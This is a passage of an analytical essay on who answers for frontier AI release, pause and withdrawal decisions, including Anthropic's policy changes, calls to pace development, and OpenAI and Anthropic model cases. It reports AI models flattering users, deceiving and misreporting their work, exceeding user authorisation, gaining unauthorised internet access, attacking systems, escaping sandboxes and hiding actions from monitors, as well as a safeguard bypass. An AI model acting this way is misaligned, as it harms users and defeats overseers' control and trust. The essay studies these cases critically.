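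Companies also create some of the pressure themselves. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. The company had warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is sincerely worried about AI but notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. If shareholders later push a company to release a model too soon, part of the responsibility traces back to the managers who sought their money, much as responsibility for a drunk driver's accident traces back to the decision to drink. This doesn't show that selling shares was wrong, since the money can also pay for safety research.

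Another problem with the excuse is that no single party is making the threat. Frances Kamm could trace responsibility for Jim's choice back to the captain who forced it on him, but the five developers put pressure on one another, so each is in Jim's position and helps put the others there. If competition excused all of them, nobody would be responsible for a trait they all chose to sell.

### "If we don't, someone else will"

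People use this sentence both as a prediction and as a justification. As a prediction, it may be only partly right. In the example, the developer that removed T kept a tenth of its users. In a market of 100 million users, that would be two million people who no longer received flattery. A rival may also need months to match a model that a company withholds, and in that time testers may find faults or legislators may act.

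The claim that rivals would fill the gap does little to excuse a company that goes ahead. Frankfurt's case suggests that someone else's readiness to do a thing does not change who did it.

Whether rivals would fill the gap can still matter to what a company should do, because it may reasonably care about what happens to users after it withdraws a model. If they would move to a model that flatters them just as much, withdrawing achieves little and does little harm, but if they would move to one that also gives wrong doses, withdrawing could make things worse. In the second case the company is arguing that someone worse will do it, which requires evidence about rivals' models and safeguards that isn't needed to argue only that someone else will.

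The prediction is true of each of the five developers because the others act on it. Each can use it to defend keeping T, although together they could remove T immediately. A developer that understands this has a reason to seek an agreement even when it has no good reason to act alone. If it never tries, it bears some responsibility for the result, although it could not have changed the market by itself.

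### Anthropic's conditional pause

Anthropic has written a version of this argument into company policy. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not comply with its own safety procedures. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this requirement with commitments that depend on other companies. Anthropic said the change responded to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

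Anthropic's policy now distinguishes what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends to the whole industry. An appendix covers three situations. Two of them involve a "highly capable" model, defined for now as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

- Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon follow. It will delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
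- Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.
- A competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

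The appendix contains no promise to delay when competitors are close behind and at least one of them is careless. That may well be the usual situation. Amodei wrote in November that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic promises to delay only on clear or strong evidence about its rivals, so it has no obligation to delay when it is uncertain about them. Companies usually know little about one another's unreleased models.

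This policy could act like the commercial floor that removed every honest candidate. If the competition is close enough, Anthropic's concern about catastrophic risk might never stop a release, however great the concern. But what rivals would do is morally relevant, and a policy that ignored it might track the relevant facts less well. The old rule also had a drawback. GovAI reports that one argument for the change was that declaring that a model had crossed a danger threshold could trigger very expensive measures or even a pause. Anthropic therefore had an incentive not to declare it, which could mislead outsiders about the risk.

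When Anthropic relies on the comparison with rivals, it has to describe their capabilities and safeguards in its Risk Report, explain how the comparison affected its assessment, and list what it did to press for regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust also have to approve the decision. Particular people therefore have to defend the claim that a rival would fill the gap, which could otherwise serve as a general excuse.

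At least one person has accepted responsibility for the change. GovAI says Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite and refers to his detailed post explaining it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which appears to be that post, contains the sentence "I take significant responsibility for this change." The writer also says Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if competitors didn't make similar ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix on competitors.

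### Calls for a common pace

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison, a software developer and blogger, later counted 1,324. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a pause. They held that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). In effect, they were denying that anyone has regulative control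 over the frontier as a whole.

The American government had already affected individual releases. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials assessed its capabilities. But each of these interventions held back one company's models, which is different from setting a pace for all companies.

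In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He said commercial incentives could cause a "race to the bottom" and proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would coordinate their pace, with a waiver from competition law, which normally restricts agreements between rivals. The United States would also seek coordination with China, starting with a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons and possibly ending in a full pause.

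Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within a day and promised to admit evaluators too. He added that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Elon Musk, who runs the rival company SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a slower pace. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down, and said Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His position amounts to trusting each company's own selection decisions. In the five-developer example, that would work for a defect users don't want, but not for a trait they would switch to a rival to get.

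President Trump rejected a slowdown because "Whoever wins AI, wins," and called fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance, as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Later that month the two governments nevertheless agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but neither has promised to slow down.

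Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November, by which time Anthropic had already postponed the training of its next model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out principles for American legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists five:

- risk assessments whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally;
- compulsory tests by agencies or licensed third parties, with regulators able to block training, internal use or release;
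- evaluators inside every frontier company;
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to build its successors, except in safety work;
- capability thresholds that a model may not pass without matching improvements in safety.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Amodei does not think voluntary measures are enough, because one company that refused to comply could endanger the public. The single holdout in the table illustrates the same point.

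Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the CEO still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Meanwhile, companies continue to compete, and Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

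### Would coordination put anyone in control?

An agreement helps only if the parties would rather all slow down than all race. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one scenario, both players prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will exploit a pause. In another, both want to race. A binding agreement could solve the first problem because it would let the players act on reasons they already share. In the second, an outsider would have to change their reasons or override them. Trump's remark suggests that he sees the contest with China as the second kind, while the signatories of the July statement see the contest between companies as the first.

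The parties must also be able to check compliance. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 permitted underground nuclear tests, which were harder to detect from a distance than tests in the atmosphere. The New Indian Express argues that a limit on how fast AI improves itself is even harder to police, because a data centre that is training a successor looks from outside like one that is answering ordinary questions. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot even confirm Anthropic's own delay, since nobody outside the company saw the original date. Evaluators with real access could reduce this problem, but Karpf doubts that they would stay independent, because they would earn far less than the people they watch and would hope to be hired by them. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to expose the fraud at Enron, and thinks such monitoring works only when a government requires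 it and can punish violations.

If both problems were solved and every developer obeyed a common rule, the mix of models would respond to somebody's reasons, and we would have to ask whose. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* warns that the established companies would benefit most, since newcomers could not afford the compliance costs. If the five developers agreed among themselves to drop T, they could as easily agree to keep a trait that suited them, and users would have no rival to turn to. That is a good reason to prefer a public rule, which affected people could influence through elections, courts or the kind of voting on thresholds that Bachmann and colleagues propose, to a private agreement.

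A public rule would also change who is accountable. At present each developer answers for its own model, and nobody clearly answers for the fact that all five flatter their users. If an agency had the power to block models, its officials could answer for what it allowed across the whole market. They would meet the tracing condition only if they understood the tests as well as the companies do, or could learn to. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, fairly objects that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it.

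Such an agency should not relieve the companies of responsibility either. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei proposes that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability, and that courts should apportion responsibility by fault. A developer that knew its model gave wrong doses would then answer for selling it even if the model had passed every official test, and an official who approved a test that left out doses would answer for that approval. Amodei has not proposed values for the capability thresholds, so the people who would answer for them have yet to be chosen.

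## What do actual releases, withdrawals and pauses show?

Some companies have publicly explained why they released, withdrew or paused a model, so outsiders can partly judge those decisions. For each decision, we can ask which human reason was at stake and whether the decision changed because of it. We can also ask who understood the risk, who had the authority to act, and whether rivals or users influenced the result. The best-documented decisions of 2025 and 2026 concern models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

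### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

These traits came from the training objective. OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, each scoring a different quality of an answer, such as correctness or safety, and the weights of the signals shape the result. For this update, the developers added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial in separate tests, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

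Nobody at OpenAI intended to make GPT-4o sycophantic, so this looks like Darwin's unconscious selection. But the company had some warning and had clearly stated a reason to avoid sycophancy. Its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while, and the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, discourages it. Researchers were already studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but OpenAI had not made that work part of its release process, and none of its release tests measured sycophancy.

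The tests OpenAI did have looked good. Users also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave a small number of them the new version and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. However, some expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before launch, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update despite these impressions because users had responded well, and later described this as "the wrong call".

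An A/B test of this kind can easily miss a serious but rare harm. Suppose an update makes 99 of every 100 users slightly happier, by 2 points on a 100-point scale, and makes the other user 50 points worse off. The average still rises by about 1.5 points. Sycophancy also raises the ratings because, as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes, sycophantic models exploit the quirks of human evaluators.

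OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The launch decision did not track the company's concern about flattery. An even more flattering version might have scored better with users. The concern could have stopped the launch only through the testers' doubts, and the company gave those too little weight to stop it. The withdrawal, four days after the rollout began, did respond to the model's behaviour, but we can't tell how much it depended on complaints. If the flattery had been subtle enough for everyone to enjoy, the feedback that alerted the company would have been favourable.

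Tracing is harder to assess. The testers had the most relevant knowledge, but someone else apparently had the authority to decide. OpenAI acknowledged that interpreting user feedback was "ultimately our responsibility", which places responsibility on the company but doesn't identify the person who made the decision. OpenAI mentions no competitor in its account. The pressure came from users' approval, and the company could have resisted it by delaying an update that it expected few people to notice.

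Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It had also said in its first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Outsiders can compare its later decisions with these promises.

### The model that users wanted back

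OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Users objected strongly, and the company restored the model for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). Some people had grown attached to GPT-4o, which had a reputation for being eager to please.

According to OpenAI (2026), subscribers said they needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. An outsider could check the first reason, and a delay of some months meets that need. The second is harder to assess, because flattery may have produced the attachment. Restoring GPT-4o satisfied both groups, so we can't tell from the decision which reason persuaded the company.

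On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, along with several other older models. The company said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day and that newer models now offered what people had missed. Business and education customers could keep using it in their own customised chatbots until 3 April, according to an OpenAI help page. At the time of the announcement, nothing changed for developers using the model through OpenAI's programming interface.

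The figure of 0.1 per cent represents 100,000 people for every hundred million daily users. It may understate attachment to GPT-4o among those who could choose it. If OpenAI counted users on free plans, and only one user in twenty (an invented figure) paid for a plan that offered GPT-4o, then 2 per cent of the people who could choose the model did so. Even 2 per cent would be a weak case for running an old model for ever, so retiring it is easy to defend on grounds of cost.

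Users' attachment to GPT-4o postponed its retirement by about six months and also influenced the next models. OpenAI said the feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gained a choice of tones, including a "Friendly" one, and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Users can now choose the warmth, which is better than an update that makes a model more flattering without telling anyone. But the trait people were attached to influenced later models although GPT-4o itself was retired. OpenAI then retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, so tracing this influence would require studying a series of models.

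The return of GPT-4o clearly followed users' wishes, but it is less clear whether anyone asked if their attachment to the model was good for them. In May 2025 OpenAI had written that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice and that it must treat this use with great care. When it announced the model's retirement, it wrote instead about preferences, usage and treating adults like adults. That position is respectable, but a company that held it for purely commercial reasons would have made the same decision. The people who protested were also paying customers, and a harmed user who had stopped using ChatGPT would have had no reason to write in.

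### Who took Claude Fable 5 off the market?

Anthropic released two models on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse, went on general sale. A small number of trusted partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. Anthropic had switched off both models by Friday night.

It did so because of a government order. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company on Friday afternoon that it needed approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered even its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot, so it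 suspended access for everybody.

As far as Anthropic could establish, a security report prompted the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. According to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and other technology executives then warned the administration, and the order followed when Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

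The administration and Anthropic describe the talks differently. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the company received a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes and no details of the threat. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei also held several calls with senior officials, in which he argued that the bypass was narrow.

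National security is a proper reason for a government to act, and the officials acted on the information they had received. But Anthropic tested several other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and some weaker models of its own, and reported that they could find the same vulnerabilities without any bypass. In the one case where Fable had also produced code to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tested could do the same. If this is right, a process that tracked the danger would have restricted either all of these models, including Fable, or none of them.

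Anthropic had an interest in reaching that result, and officials may have worried about any gap in the safeguards of its most powerful model, whatever this report contained. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers at the government's request, which is some evidence that the concern went beyond Anthropic. But the administration and Anthropic were already in conflict. According to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), the Defense Department had called the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. We can't tell whether a company on better terms with the administration would have received the same letter.

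The government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Users regained access to Fable on 1 July. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests. It blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Axios reported that it remained unclear which changes had satisfied the Commerce Department, especially on access by foreigners, the subject of the order. Lutnick wrote that his office had approved Fable to ensure agreement across the government and to "strengthen America's leadership in AI", a purpose that has little to do with whether someone could bypass the safeguards.

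Unusually, a named official was answerable for this decision. Lutnick had the authority and signed the letter, but it contained no specifics, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic had much of the technical evidence but, once the letter arrived, no legal power to keep the model on sale abroad. Government staff had also helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch. During the suspension, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of Lutnick's department, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. The department was therefore better placed to understand its decision when it lifted the controls than when it imposed them.

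Commercial interests were present throughout, though it is hard to say how much they mattered. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so simple rivalry doesn't explain its warning very well. As Bove points out, Anthropic had just filed for its stock market listing and relied on federal contracts, which gave it strong reasons to reach an agreement with the government. It promised the government earlier access to new models and staff to help test them. Anthropic had objected to the order partly because it wanted a transparent process set out in law, but it got a private understanding with the officials who had issued the order.

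### The August pause and the release of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyber risk in its *Preparedness Framework*, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at this level can find unknown security flaws and ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a leading developer had publicly slowed a model specifically because of cyber concerns. But OpenAI had said it would eventually release Astra.

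A second reason was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company then stopped certain frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to isolate its training systems better, expand monitoring and raise its standards for model behaviour. Smaller runs then continued under stricter controls. OpenAI held back larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra until it had set higher requirements for them. It restarted the main run on 28 August and kept some smaller experiments on hold.

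This gradual restart is better evidence of tracking than a single announcement would be, because OpenAI treated runs differently according to the risk it saw in them and made their resumption depend on particular repairs. However, OpenAI itself decided what the repairs were and when they were good enough.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round its cyber rules, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, refused 59 per cent. Another test gave the models very hard tasks and a forbidden shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to take the shortcut in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, at first to a limited group of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra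 debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company has broadly deployed.

By the end of September, however, the UK's AI Security Institute had found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a model can behave well in one test and badly in another. But OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, and executives who relied on the company's own tests would have viewed it more favourably than people who also knew the institute's results. Their decision may have tracked the reason they gave, to avoid unauthorised actions, without fully tracking the facts.

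Competition did not prevent the pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that OpenAI announced its halt to some training days after Anthropic had insisted that its own precautions were good enough to carry on, and that both companies were preparing to sell shares. OpenAI slowed down while its closest rival did not, at least for a few weeks. OpenAI also gave up fairly little by pausing. Astra came out 27 days after the first announcement, and the company had never put the release itself in doubt. Concern about cyber risk changed when the model appeared, what safeguards it had and who could use its most advanced abilities. This evidence alone doesn't show whether that concern could have stopped the model altogether.

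### Eleven days in September

OpenAI soon had to stop again after an agent in a training run gained limited internet access on 20 September, although the company had meant it to work offline. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. The company then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and disclosed the incident on 25 September.

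That interval of two and a half hours is a small test of the tracing condition. The company's instruments had detected the problem, so the test was whether the alert reached someone who understood it and could stop a very expensive run. If the person on duty had to find a manager first, then for much of that time one person knew about the problem and another had the authority to stop the run.

Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. They succeeded in some cases and found previously unknown flaws. The company fixed these, tightened its network restrictions and resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The successful breakouts are a reason to take the exercise seriously. If the agents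 had found nothing, outsiders would not have known whether the environments were secure or the agents had searched badly.

OpenAI made the restart public on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed everything that affected the safeguards on its public products. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI therefore relied on its own judgement of the repairs when it decided to resume, and nobody outside the company could have objected before it did.

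### A cancelled release and a surviving model

During the September pause OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, saying on 28 September that the model had not met its standards. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays the *Wall Street Journal*'s account that, in internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that also attributes the cancellation to safety standards. A different model had reached the internet on 20 September, so the cancellation was a judgement on GPT-6.1 Astra's own behaviour.

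The model also had a commercial advantage because it was less prone to giving up before finishing a hard task, which OpenAI calls laziness. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its instructions. The cancellation probably hurt the company commercially, since it came just before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products.

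In April 2025 the company gave more weight to users' enthusiasm than to its testers' doubts about behaviour. Seventeen months later it refused a release over such doubts despite a gain in usefulness, as it had promised in the meantime. The refusal is more informative because GPT-6 Astra had been released less than four weeks earlier, which shows that the company's review process did not reject every model.

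Two differences weaken the comparison. The testers in 2025 had only an impression that something was off, while the staff in 2026 had test results, so OpenAI may respond better to test results than to people's unease. And by September 2026 the company was disclosing one security incident after another. Releasing a deceptive model then would have harmed users and damaged the company's reputation, so a company that cared only about its reputation would probably also have cancelled the launch.

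OpenAI cancelled the release but planned to find out what had caused the faults and keep refining the underlying model, which could help shape future versions of GPT-6, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The company thus made two selection decisions, one to keep the model from the public and another to allow it to have successors. Jain told the *Journal* that the bar is particularly high for models that reach users, which implies that a model can fall below it and still be useful inside the company.

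Continuing is not unreasonable, since engineers can study a known fault and may learn to remove it. But the same training may have produced both the persistence and the overreach, so a successor trained for persistence could also overreach in a less visible way. Repeated attempts at the same tests also make it more likely that a faulty version will pass by luck. If each faulty version has a 5 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. A later version of GPT-6.1 Astra would therefore need to pass tests that its developers had not used while refining it.

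OpenAI met no customer protest when it stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, which nobody outside the company had used. GPT-4o was harder to remove because subscribers had already built work habits and attachments around it. Anthropic likewise complained that Fable 5 was already deployed to hundreds of millions of people when the order came.

Of the company officials in these cases, Jain also comes closest to the person the tracing condition requires. She understood the faults, explained them under her own name and accepted that the choice had drawbacks. But she may not have made the decision, since OpenAI's framework leaves releases to the chief executive or a designate.

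### The cases side by side

The table sets each decision against the two conditions. The verdicts depend on what the companies and reporters have made public.

| Decision | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Launch of the GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Failed for flattery: users' approval outweighed testers' doubts | Weak: the testers noticed something, and an unnamed decision-maker launched |
| Withdrawal of the update | Met after four days, with help from users' feedback | The company accepted responsibility; no person did so publicly |
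| Return and retirement of GPT-4o | Met for subscribers' stated wishes, uncertain for their welfare | As above |
| Suspension of Fable 5, June 2026 | Partial: officials acted on a security report but left similar models alone | Split: Lutnick had the authority, Anthropic much of the evidence |
| August pause and release of GPT-6 Astra | Met for timing and safeguards; outside tests cast doubt on the facts | The framework names a decision-maker, who relied on company tests |
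| September pause | Mostly met: the restart waited for repairs | Uncertain: outside evaluators had not verified the repairs |
| Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra | Met for the release, open for its successors | Fairly strong: a named expert explained the decision |

Most of these entries rest on the companies' own accounts. OpenAI chose what to admit about the GPT-4o update, and Anthropic chose which models to compare with Fable 5. These accounts are still useful, especially when a company admits a mistake, since it had little to gain from inventing one. But the AI Security Institute's results on Astra show how much an outside test can change our understanding, and there is no such test for several of these decisions.

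The sample is also skewed toward failed and cancelled launches, because hardly anyone reports the routine approval of a sound model. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year and published its long explanation about the one that failed. Developers had also tested many small adjustments separately before combining them into each update, and the versions they dropped have no public history. So we can't use these cases to estimate how often selection decisions track human reasons. The public record could look much the same if a company had quietly approved ten flattering models for every one it withdrew.

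Nobody can observe what a company would have chosen if its reasons had been different, and in most of these cases several reasons supported the same choice. Safety and reputation both favoured the pauses, and usage and cost both favoured retiring GPT-4o. The most informative decisions are those where the reasons conflicted. In April 2025 the company released the update because of its good ratings, despite testers' doubts. In September 2026 it held back a more persistent model that was ready to sell because safety staff found it too deceptive. Two decisions by one company, in very different circumstances, are too few to show which is typical.
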